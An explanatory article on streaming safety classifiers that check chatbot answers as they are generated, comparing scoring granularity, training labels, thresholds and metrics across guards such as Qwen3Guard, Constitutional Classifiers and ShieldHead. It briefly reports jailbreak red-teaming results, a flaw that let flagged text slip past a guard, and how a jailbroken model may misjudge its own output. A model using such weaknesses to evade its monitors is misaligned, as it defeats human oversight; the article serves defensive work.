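# Choosing the unit of analysis for classifiers that check AI output as it streams

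## How a streamed answer is checked

A streaming guard is a safety classifier that checks an AI chatbot's output while the chatbot is still writing it. Companies use guards because the language models behind chatbots sometimes produce text that their makers trained them to avoid, such as a private person's home address. Most chatbots show an answer a few words at a time, so the guard has to classify unfinished text. Researchers disagree about the best unit of analysis, which is the piece of text that the guard classifies. It could be each token (the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step), each sentence, a window of fixed length, or the whole answer.

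### Why the text arrives in pieces

A language model writes one token at a time. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. To produce each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, then selects one and adds it to the end of the text. Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* explains this process in detail. A guard cannot check anything beyond the newest token because the model has not written it yet.

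A service could wait for the last token and then send the whole answer. Streaming means sending the text on as the model produces it, and the point is to get something on screen sooner. Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025), in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, timed a chat interface both ways. The first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without, depending mostly on the model and its provider. (For the slowest replies, streaming did not always help.)

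Even a delay of a second or so may matter, because users react to waiting. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, the French government's site for comparing chatbots, and found that each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. They also found that people rate text more highly when they watch it unfold. The same stored answer won 57% of its decisive blind votes when it streamed and 29% when the site showed it all at once. A service that holds an answer back until a guard has finished may therefore get both fewer follow-up questions and lower ratings. It could avoid the lower ratings by replaying the cleared text at reading speed, but users would still have to wait for the replay to start.

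### Scores and thresholds

A guard takes in text and returns a numerical score. OpenAI's moderation model, for instance, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each harm category, and OpenAI advises developers in its guide to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks. Services usually act on a score by setting a threshold. If the score reaches or exceeds it, the service stops the stream, replaces the answer with a refusal or sends the answer to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones. Some guards use several thresholds. *PGuard* (2026), for example, sets one for each harm category.

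All of this works without trouble on a user's prompt, which arrives complete. A streamed answer reaches the guard as a series of prefixes, each containing the text written so far, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) attributes the difficulty of streaming moderation to this difference. OpenAI's *Streaming responses* warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate, and a developer who requests moderation scores with a streamed answer gets them only after the model has finished.

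*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) separates deciding whether text breaks the rules from stepping in before that text reaches the user. Moderators of finished documents never had this second job. Text can't be recalled once it is on the screen, so a guard can correctly identify a violation and still act too late.

### Five choices in one phrase

OpenAI's streaming guide shows a short answer, a joke, as it arrives: "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything!" It comes in twelve pieces, which can be treated here as tokens. The question mark is the sixth piece and the exclamation mark is the twelfth. Suppose a classifier must catch answers that defame people.

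Someone has to choose whether the guard scores the answer after each of its twelve tokens, after the sixth and twelfth, or only at the end.

What text the guard receives at each of those moments is a separate decision. The second sentence alone, "Because they make up everything!", looks very much like an accusation of lying, but with the first sentence it is a pun about atoms. The guard may also receive the user's prompt.

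Guards also differ in the labels they are trained on. If the last three tokens of a different twelve-token answer are harmful, a response-level label, which is one label for the complete answer, marks the whole answer unsafe, while a token-level label marks only those three tokens. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, point out that a response-level label does not show where the harm begins. Guards that score equally often can be trained on different kinds of label. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, compare two guards that both score every token. Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on the position of the first unsafe token, while Constitutional Classifiers were trained to predict the full answer's label from each prefix. A guard can also be trained on complete answers and then given incomplete ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*,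 found that earlier work on stopping answers early did this, and that the mismatch lowered performance.

A decision rule turns the twelve scores into a verdict. Suppose the guard gives the joke 0.1 everywhere except at "up", where the score rises to 0.8 until "everything" arrives. With a threshold of 0.7, a rule that uses the highest score would stop the joke, but a rule that requires two scores in a row above the threshold would let it through.

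The last choice is the release unit, the amount of text the service holds back and then shows all at once. It could be a token, a sentence or the entire joke, and its boundaries need not match the scoring points.

Commercial tools already let developers set several of these separately. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a manual page for a toolkit that puts guards around language models, lists one setting for how often the guard runs (every 200 tokens by default), another for how much of the previous chunk it rereads (50 tokens), and a third for whether the user gets the text before the check (the default) or after it. Amazon's cloud service instead holds each chunk until the scan is complete by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, but developers who care more about speed can switch that off. Research systems mix the choices too.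 ResponseGuard, the system in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), is a classifier for whole answers that is rerun on the answer so far at the end of each sentence, so the label "sentence-level guard" would describe only one of its five settings.

### The scoring schedule

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, who favour checking at sentence ends, supply a compact notation for the first choice. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ an answer of $T$ tokens. A scoring schedule is the list of positions at which the guard gives a score:

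$$\Gamma(y) = (\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_K), \qquad 1 \le \gamma_1 < \dots < \gamma_K \le T.$$

Each scoring position may depend only on the prompt and the text up to that point. This rules out schedules like "score just before the harm starts", which would be ideal but depend on later text.

Token-level checking is the schedule $(1, 2, \dots, T)$, with as many scores as tokens. Whole-response checking is $(T)$, a single score. These are the two extremes, and everything else lies between. For the joke, the sentence schedule is $(6, 12)$, and a fixed window of five tokens gives $(5, 10, 12)$, the last window being a short one. At each scoring point $\gamma$ the guard acts if

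$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_\gamma) \ge \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold.

The condition includes everything from $y_1$ onwards, even when the schedule is every token. A token-level classifier therefore judges each token in context, though some descriptions suggest otherwise. Yu and colleagues describe token-level guards as working on fragments. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *FreoStream* that existing ones judge "based solely on the logit of the current token", a logit being the raw number behind a probability. That is a fair description of where the software reads the number, but the network computes it from the prompt and all the earlier tokens, and their formal definition includes both. HaloGuard 2.0 works this way, as do the versions of *PGuard* that carry a running state through the text. That state takes in every token, even if the service requests a score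 only occasionally.

A token-level guard scores each token without the text that follows. At the sixth token of the joke, it has the same text as a sentence-level guard that reads the whole prefix. But it has already given five scores, on "Why", "Why don't" and so on, and any of those could have set off a false alarm or caught a problem up to five tokens sooner.

### Four ways to be wrong

A guard that checks finished text can miss a harmful answer (a false negative) or flag a safe one (a false positive). Lenin and colleagues add two errors that come with streaming: stopping partway through an answer that would have stayed safe, and stopping only after the user has seen harmful text.

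An answer that begins "Her home address is" might continue with a street and a number, or with "not something I can share". A guard that stops the stream at "is" is wrong in the second case, even if most such openings do lead to an address. The operator of a live service will not find out which case it was, because the model never wrote the ending. Benchmarks avoid this problem by feeding stored, complete answers to the guard piece by piece.

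Now suppose the address does follow, and the score passes the threshold at the postcode. If the service releases every token immediately, the user has already read the street and the number, whereas a service that checks each whole sentence before releasing it has shown none of the address. The guard gives the same score at the same token in both services, so whether it stops the answer in time depends on the release unit as well as the scores.

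### What the usual measures count

Most published results start from three numbers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the guard flags. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is high only when both are. If 20 answers out of 100 are harmful and a guard flags 25, of which 16 are harmful, then precision is 64%, recall is 80% and F1 is 0.71. The false positive rate is a different figure again: 9 of the 80 safe answers, or about 11%.

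When Lenin and colleagues score HaloGuard 2.0 on benchmarks, they count an answer as flagged if the decision rule fires at any token, so a stop on the last word scores the same as a stop on the first. By that measure, their token-level guard averages 83.6 (F1 multiplied by 100) on six English benchmarks, the same as the best version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which waits for the whole answer. The tie suggests that streaming guards need not be less accurate, but because the scores ignore timing, they don't show which of the two would have protected a user.

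Yu and colleagues measure timing with Detection@$k$, the share of harmful answers that the guard flags at or before sentence $k$. They also report the average sentence at which the first flag comes, and a streaming false positive rate, which counts a safe answer as wrongly flagged if any of its prefixes sets off the guard. These metrics are better suited to the problem, but they need careful reading. Their "sentences" also end at commas and run to about ten tokens, so "within two sentences" means roughly fifteen English words. The average covers only the answers that the guard caught, so a guard can improve its average by missing the late cases altogether. More seriously, Detection@$k$ counts from the start of the answer, not from the onset, the first point at which the answer has become unsafe. If the harm begins in sentence five, a guard can succeed on Detection@2 only by flagging text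 that is still harmless, and the metric doesn't show whether the guard predicted the harm or reacted to the prompt.

### Four positions

Some favor judging the whole response because an answer's meaning is settled only when it ends. Supporters of scoring every token object that the user has already read the answer by then. Others prefer to check after each sentence, so that the classifier flags problems at points where a thought is complete. Fixed windows appeal to engineers who want a predictable number of checks regardless of punctuation.

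Much of the disagreement is about the other four choices. Developers must decide whether to label "Her home address is" as unsafe in the training data when the answer goes on to give the address. They must also decide how many high scores it should take to stop an answer, and how the classifier should treat a list whose items are each harmless but harmful together. Rereading more of the earlier text might help with such a list, but it might also make a short harmful passage harder to detect among pages of harmless prose. Finally, the service's operators must decide how long users should wait for text and how much harmful text they can be shown before the stream stops.

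## The case for judging the whole response

Suppose a chatbot writes, "There is a rumour that the mayor took bribes. She did not. The court dismissed the case." There is some reason to flag this as defamation after the first sentence, but none after the third. A response can also start out harmless and become harmful, for example by declining to share somebody's address and then sharing it. Supporters of whole-response checking conclude that a classifier should judge the response once, after the model has finished.

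This argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Later sentences can withdraw an accusation or show that a cruel remark belongs to a character in a story, but they can hardly make a leaked address safe. Once the address appears, there is little benefit in waiting for the rest of the response before classifying it.

Whole answers are also easier to label than individual tokens. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes collecting token-level labels as a main obstacle to training guards that score every token. The team asked annotators to mark the first harmful sentence in an answer, because annotators seldom agree on the first harmful token, and it still had to drop answers on which they disagreed about the sentence. Safety policies are also easier to apply to whole answers. The team's policy prohibits the unauthorised disclosure of personal information, and a reader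 can check a finished answer against that rule without deciding which word broke it.

A guard that runs once per answer can also take longer over each check. Its operators can pick a larger model or let the guard write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which would be impractical after every token.

### What the guards read and write

Llama Guard, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is an early example. Lenin and colleagues describe its approach as instruction-following, in which the guard receives a list of risk categories along with the text and classifies the text accordingly. The same model can judge a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer. It writes a safety verdict, followed by any hazard categories that apply. This output is so short that *RePolicy* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, capped it at 16 tokens for Llama Guard 4, a later version. *RePolicy* set that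 guard's context limit at 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 English words, so a conversation can be too long even for a guard that judges whole responses.

Qwen3Guard-Gen works similarly but writes more. Its input contains a description of the task, the safety policies and categories, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. It writes whether the answer is safe, controversial or unsafe, its category of harm, and whether the chatbot refused the request. "Controversial" is for content that some services would allow and others wouldn't. To find examples, the Qwen Team trained one set of models to be strict and another to be lenient, then gave this label to texts that the two sets classified differently. Operators can treat controversial answers as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

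OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from 2025, takes a policy written by the operator as input, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the model. It generates written reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a label.

Shieldstral also accepts custom rules, but it skips the reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, reduce every moderation task to a yes/no question. The guard reads an instruction that sets the strictness, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text to judge, which can be an answer together with its prompt. It produces one number. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the raw values that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next token, the score is

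$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two values. When they are equal, the score is 0.5, which is also the threshold, and when the "yes" value is higher by 1, the score is about 0.73. To make the guard's answer depend on the question, Calvi and colleagues trained it on the same text with different questions. A violent message gets "yes" when the question is about violence and "no" when the question is about some other harm.

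These designs make it possible to check whether size and reasoning justify the extra time and computation. On a collection of standard text benchmarks, which includes prompts as well as answers, Calvi and colleagues report the same average F1, 84.9, for Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion. On a set of unfamiliar, finely divided policies, the larger guard did better, by 94.1 to 91.3. They attribute this partly to its size and partly to its reasoning, which can break an unfamiliar policy down into more familiar ones. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning helps guards apply custom policies, but that longer reasoning adds little, and unrestricted reasoning made the guards take 2.7 times as long. A service that writes its own rules, or changes them often, therefore has more reason to wait for a guard that reasons than a service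 with ordinary rules, which may not gain much from the extra time and computation.

### The accuracy advantage

If the end of an answer matters, guards that wait for it should make fewer mistakes than guards that don't. The Qwen Team made the most direct comparison by building both kinds from the same family of models and testing them on the same benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives the average F1 of the whole-response Qwen3Guard-Gen, then that of the token-level Qwen3Guard-Stream. The columns give guard size in billions of parameters.

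| Answers in | 0.6 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 / 79.2 | 83.7 / 81.8 | 83.9 / 81.1 |
| Chinese | 84.9 / 81.9 | 87.3 / 84.9 | 87.1 / 85.0 |
| 17 languages | 74.2 / 70.6 | 78.1 / 75.5 | 77.6 / 75.8 |

Gen scores higher than Stream in all nine comparisons, by 1.8 to 3.6 points. On English answers, the smallest Gen scores higher than the largest Stream. These averages are slightly inflated because the team chose strict or loose mode for each benchmark according to which gave the higher F1, which the operator of a live service couldn't do. But the team did this for both guards.

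The gap varies a lot between benchmarks. For the largest English guards, it is 5.9 points on SafeRLHF and 4.8 on XSTest, a set built around harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On a set that includes the reasoning some models write before they answer, it is only 0.4, and the middle-sized Stream scores higher than the middle-sized Gen, 85.4 to 84.0. This is odd if Gen's advantage comes from seeing the whole text, because the team describes such reasoning as long and unstructured, so early judgements ought to go wrong most often there.

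The comparison also can't isolate the value of seeing the ending, because Gen and Stream differ in other ways. Gen takes written policies as input and generates its verdict as text, while Stream produces scores through a small classification layer. The team also trained them on different labels, although it used Gen's verdicts to help make Stream's. By the last token, Stream has processed the same full answer as Gen. Its disadvantage is that it can't reverse a flag once two consecutive tokens score above the threshold, whatever comes later.

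Newer guards have closed the gap in reported scores, but those scores are limited evidence for streaming. Yu and colleagues report an average F1 of 88.7 for SentGuard, their sentence-level guard, against 88.5 for the largest Qwen3Guard. SentGuard was tested on complete answers, so its scores show that training on prefixes needn't worsen a guard's judgement of finished text, but they don't measure how well it judges text as it arrives. Its lead also depends on StreamSafe, a test set that Yu and colleagues made from the same kind of data they trained on. On the other four benchmarks, Qwen3Guard leads by 86.8 to 86.2.

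HaloGuard 2.0's tie with Qwen3Guard-Gen is better evidence, because HaloGuard's decision rule can stop an answer at any token. The model has only 0.8 billion parameters. Lenin and colleagues, who work for the company that makes HaloGuard, searched for a good decision rule on the benchmarks themselves, but the score falls only from 83.6 to 83.3 on data held out from that search. The largest version of Gen scores 83.9 on the same six sets when the better of its modes is used for each benchmark. These differences are too small to base a choice on.

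So most of the two or three points that Stream loses to Gen may come from training, and a better-trained streaming guard can recover them. This doesn't mean that endings are unimportant. Lenin and colleagues note that in typical collections nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token. Such benchmarks contain few answers like the one about the mayor, so a guard that misjudged all of them might lose very little F1.

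Averages from different papers are also a poor basis for ranking guards. The Qwen Team's English average covers seven benchmarks, HaloGuard's covers six and SentGuard's covers five. Scores can differ widely even on benchmarks with the same name. The largest Qwen3Guard scores at most 70.5 on SafeRLHF in the Qwen Team's report and 93.2 on Safe-RLHF in Yu and colleagues' paper. Llama Guard 3 scores 45.2 in the first and 88.7 in the second, so the two teams almost certainly used different samples or labels. SentGuard's average is five points higher than HaloGuard's, but different test sets could easily explain that gap.

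A guard's good score on complete answers is a poor guide to how it will behave on incomplete ones. Yu and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter Gen, an accurate whole-response guard, and reran it at the end of each of their short sentences as the answer grew. It raised more false alarms than Stream on all five benchmarks. The difference was between one and five percentage points on four of them, but on StreamSafe, which includes the model's reasoning, Gen flagged 45% of safe answers at some point, compared with 13% for Stream. Gen also caught more of the harmful answers within two sentences on every benchmark, so it is quicker to flag unfinished text in general.

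### What a late verdict can still do

The obvious objection to checking the whole response is that the verdict comes too late unless the service gives up streaming. Lenin and colleagues consider it suitable for auditing answers in bulk but inadequate for live chat. Yu and colleagues add that the model wastes computation by finishing answers that a guard should have stopped.

For a service that streams and has no other output guard, this objection is hard to rebut. But protecting the reader is only one reason to check a response. Often the reader is the person who asked for the harmful text, and the company needs to know what that person is trying to do. If a chatbot gives out somebody's address and the verdict comes ten seconds later, the company can still send the conversation to a human reviewer, suspend the account, or warn the person who lives there.

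Timing doesn't matter in training either. The Qwen Team used Gen to judge finished answers while training a small chatbot to be safer. When the reward depended only on Gen's verdict, the trained chatbot refused 96.6% of a test set made up mostly of harmful requests. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 86.5%, according to a separate, much larger model, and refusals fell from 12.9% to 5.3%.

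Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, relies on verdicts made after a reply is complete to find misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a human should look at it and whether Claude refused, and includes a one-sentence explanation. The unit is the whole conversation so far, not just the latest answer. The check takes little compute because the servers still hold the calculations Claude made while reading and writing the conversation, and the assessment is only a few tokens long.

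On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, which could both miss the same conversation. A 1% false positive rate can also produce many false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, then out of 100,000 conversations the system would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 999. That is far too many false alarms for blocking people automatically, but it is workable for choosing what to review, especially if a priority score ranks the flagged conversations. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers.

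O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that when a model judges its own conversation, a jailbreak that persuaded it to answer may also persuade it that the answer was fine. A separate guard, even a less capable one, hasn't been subjected to that persuasion. The overall 78% doesn't settle this, because it includes conversations in which Claude refused and so wasn't persuaded. A rate for only the conversations in which Claude complied would be a fairer test. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and independent controls, and Anthropic uses self-assessment as one of several layers.

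Runway, which makes AI video generators, has designed and tested a system that combines live checks with a final one. Its older models finished a video before the user saw any of it, so a classifier could scan the whole video first. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the new system, which is for unreleased models that play video while still generating it. A fast classifier checks frames during the stream and stops it if it finds a problem, typically in under half a second. Runway then checks the whole video before the user can download or share it, because frames that look harmless individually may be a problem together.

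The final check can't undo what the user has watched, but it can keep the video from spreading. Text services gain less from this arrangement, since a user can copy an answer off the screen. They would gain more when the text has yet to be sent, as with an email that a chatbot has drafted on screen.

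## The case for scoring at every token

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Her home address is 14 Mill Lane, Ashford." A guard that scores every token can stop the stream at "14". One that scores whole sentences gives its first score when the address is complete, and one that scores whole answers may give it several paragraphs later. Token-level scoring allows the earliest possible stop, because the model produces nothing smaller than a token. The service also needs to hold back very little text. ADTGuard, built by Wei and colleagues, for example, checks each token just before the user sees it.

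A guard can score every token without reprocessing the whole answer each time. Most language models process text from left to right, so the internal values they compute for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A guard built on such a model can store these values and process only the newest token at each step. By the end of a 200-token answer, it has processed 200 tokens and given 200 scores. A guard that started again from the beginning each time would have processed 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 tokens. Li and colleagues criticise this repeated processing in earlier attempts to check unfinished answers. Training is also more efficient, because one pass over a stored answer produces a prediction for every prefix.

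Scoring every token also lets the operator choose which scores to use, such as only those at sentence ends. A guard that runs only at sentence ends can't supply the scores in between.

### Forecasting the whole answer

Anthropic published a guard of this kind in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of guards, one for users' prompts and one for the chatbot's output, designed to resist universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give answers it was trained to refuse, and a universal one works on almost any question in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content, which language models used to generate most of the training examples.

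The output guard is a language model with a small addition called a linear value head. At each token, the model produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The value head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a sigmoid function turns the total into a probability.

What matters most is the question that this probability answers. Sharma and colleagues train the guard to predict, from each prefix, whether the complete answer will be harmful. Let $y$ be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_t$ be the guard's estimate after $t$ tokens. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

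$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t).$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is $-\log p_t$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p_t)$ for a safe one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the standard loss for predicting the next token. Including it continues to train the network on its original task, which helps prevent overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

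Every prefix of an answer gets the same label, including the prefixes that come before any harm. If 100 training answers begin "Her home address is" and 30 of them go on to give the address, a score of 0.3 at "is" minimises the total loss there. The score is therefore a forecast. With a threshold of 0.5, the stream would continue past "is" and stop if the next token raised the score above the threshold.

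Let $v_t$ be the value head's probability at token $t$. We can set $p_t$ to the current value, $p_t = v_t$, which is simpler, or to the highest value so far, $p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} v_\tau$. Sharma and colleagues argue that the highest value is closer to how the guard works in use. A service can't take back the decision to stop an answer, so once a high score triggers a stop, later scores don't matter.

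In the safe answer with the joke about atoms, the only high score was the 0.8 at "up", the tenth of twelve tokens. If training uses the current value, this spike adds $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.6$ to the loss once. If training uses the highest value so far, the spike also counts at the eleventh and twelfth tokens and adds about 4.8 in total. In the answer that reports a rumour about the mayor and then denies it, a spike at the accusation would likewise count at least three times. Training on the highest value therefore teaches the guard to keep its score low until the text is less ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues found that this improved performance.

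It also makes training less stable. Training adjusts only the scores that affect the loss, and with the highest value that means a single position. In the joke, the last three terms all push down the score at "up", while the scores at "everything" and the exclamation mark get no correction at all. Early in training, when the scores are still close to arbitrary, the position that happens to be highest may not be an informative one. Sharma and colleagues therefore begin with the current value, which corrects every position, and move gradually to the highest:

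$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,v_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} v_\tau.$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by the time training is three-quarters complete.

The results are good, but most of them are for the two guards together. In an early test, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the system. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But that version also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased compute by 23.7%.

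On a sample of queries from the early test, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the chatbot alone, 2% with the prompt guard added and 0.5% with both guards. The prompt guard stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the output guard cut the remaining successes by three-quarters. We can't tell from these figures whether an output guard that ran once per sentence would have done as well. Fast detection doesn't guarantee that the output stops quickly. In the early test, one attack seemed to have succeeded completely until the team found a software flaw that let through up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged the output.

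### Labelling single words

Constitutional Classifiers learn from labels on whole answers, so nobody has to decide which words are harmful. Li and colleagues took the opposite approach with the Streaming Content Monitor, also from 2025. They describe its score as the current token's contribution to the answer's harmfulness. The monitor is supposed to give high scores to the harmful words themselves, whereas a forecasting guard might raise its score at the word "address" because an address often follows.

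That requires a label for every word, so Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers. A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. The team discarded answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole answer. Software then identified each word's part of speech. Nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences got a harmful label. Words such as "of" and "the" got a harmless one, as did every word in the harmless sentences. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, this procedure marked 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words as harmful.

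Before labelling words by grammar, Li and colleagues tried two more direct methods. The first compared how likely each word was according to a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of the same model, and labelled the words with a large difference. The second asked GPT-4o-mini to make a harmful text harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and labelled the deleted words. When the team read through the results, neither set of labels looked reasonable. Guards trained on them reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers) of 89.9 and 92.8, against 97.9 with the grammatical labels. These scores are for verdicts on whole answers, so they show that the grammatical labels are useful for training, but not whether they mark the right words.

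It's hard to say which words should be labelled harmful. The rule labels "home" and "address" as harmful in "Her home address is 14 Mill Lane, Ashford", but as harmless in "Her home address is on file at the school". Read strictly, it would also label "14" in the first sentence as harmless, because a numeral isn't a noun, verb or adjective, even though a stranger would need the number to find the house.

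The two sentences are identical up to "is". No guard could give "address" a high score in one and a low score in the other, since the words that separate them haven't been generated yet. It can at best learn how often sentences with this opening turn out to be harmful. So the monitor's score is also at least partly a forecast, and the main difference is that its labels concern the rest of the sentence instead of the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues accept some of this, since they want the monitor to take account of text that may follow and acknowledge that their labels may miss subtler kinds of harm. A noun isn't harmful apart from its sentence, so a high score on one is better understood as a warning that the sentence may turn out to be harmful.

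The monitor's loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}.$$

$L_{\text{tok}}$ compares each token's score with its label. $L_{\text{hol}}$ trains a second scorer, which scores the whole answer from the network's internal values at the last token. Both scorers share one network, so training the second helps shape the internal values that the first uses. Li and colleagues remove the second scorer after training. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the loss terms.

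$L_{\text{logic}}$ ties the two scorers together with a rule: if the whole answer is harmful, at least one token must be. Let $h$ be the score for the whole answer and $m$ the highest score of any token. Then

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - h + hm).$$

If the whole-answer scorer gives a high harm score ($h = 0.9$) and no token scores as harmful ($m = 0.2$), the penalty is about 1.27. Raising $m$ to 0.95 reduces it to about 0.05. Li and colleagues also want harmless answers to contain no harmful tokens, but the formula doesn't enforce this. With $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.95$, the penalty is only 0.005. The term therefore trains the guard to find harm but does almost nothing to prevent false alarms.

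Their tests fit this reading for two of the three model sizes. When they trained the largest monitor without the term, its false positive rate fell from 2.3% to 0.7%, but its recall on harmful answers fell from 97.2% to 92.4%. Both rates also fell for the smallest monitor, while the middle one's false positive rate rose and its recall fell.

The next table gives the main result, in macro F1. Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on complete answers, then tested them on both complete answers and growing prefixes. The last column shows the monitor's scores. The monitor stops an answer once it has scored a few tokens as harmful.

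| Parameters (billions) | Classifier, complete answers | Same classifier, prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

At the two smaller sizes, the monitor almost matches a classifier that sees the complete answer. It does better than the classifier at the largest size, but the classifier there is oddly weak, worse than much smaller versions. On average, the monitor had read only 18% of a harmful answer when it stopped the output. The middle column is a strong argument against running a whole-answer classifier on prefixes. When run this way, the largest one flagged 37% of safe answers.

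Both headline figures need qualification. In FineHarm, almost half the sentences in a harmful answer are harmful, and harmful words are spread fairly evenly throughout, so a guard usually has something harmful to find early on. The same procedure also labelled the training and test answers. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest monitor on three outside benchmarks, where its F1 for harmful answers averaged 74.5, compared with 97.2 on FineHarm. Differences in what the benchmarks count as harmful explain some of the drop, since the best whole-response guard in the same test averaged only 78.0.

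Fang and colleagues also checked whether early stops came at the right place. They had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers, then recorded where each guard stopped the answer. The monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to stop before the marked token. A stop that early relies on a prediction that unsafe text will follow, so the average of 18% partly measures how readily the monitor stops answers on such predictions.

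### Reading the chatbot's own activations

The output guard in Constitutional Classifiers is a second language model that reads everything the chatbot writes. But the chatbot has already processed the same text, and its internal values (its activations) may hold most of the information a guard needs. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In *PGuard*, a single pass through the model both predicts the next token and scores the text so far.

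Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, attached a small network to the chatbot's last layer, alongside the part that picks the next token. They had labels only for whole prompts and whole answers, so they started by giving each token the label of its prompt or answer. This mislabels words like "the" in an unsafe answer. To correct such labels, they kept a running average of the activations of tokens that the small network most confidently classified as safe, and another for those it most confidently classified as unsafe. During training, they shifted each token's label towards safe or unsafe, depending on which average its activations resembled more.

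ShieldHead takes 0.4 milliseconds to score a token, while an 8-billion-parameter chatbot takes 48 milliseconds to write one. Its F1 averaged 84.3 on two sets of answers, about the same as the 84.1 of WildGuard, a full-sized guard model that checks complete answers. It also uses context. In one example, it scored the word "steal" as risky in a user's prompt but not in the reply, where "not permissible to" came before it.

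Xuan and colleagues are among the few to have tested scores on individual tokens, using their guard ShieldHead. Two people labelled 2,694 tokens from 30 conversations, marking everything after the first unsafe token as unsafe, which made 65% of the tokens unsafe. ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7, only about 6 points more than a guard would have scored by flagging every token.

A probe can perform much worse while an answer is streaming than it does once the answer is complete. Li, Wu and colleagues at Alibaba measured both in *Kelp* (2025). They had ten open models answer prompts from existing safety datasets, then scored each guard both by its verdict at the last token and by a streaming rule that flags an answer if any token scores as harmful. On prompts from the WildGuard dataset, their reproduction of ShieldHead had an F1 of 58.5 by its last-token verdict but only 33.1 by the streaming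 rule.

Kelp, their own probe, differs from ShieldHead in two ways. The first is a memory. ShieldHead scores each token from the activations at that position alone (though these reflect the earlier text), while Kelp carries forward a list of numbers $s_t$ that summarises the evidence so far:

$$s_t = (1 - z_t)\,s_{t-1} + z_t\,\hat{s}_t.$$

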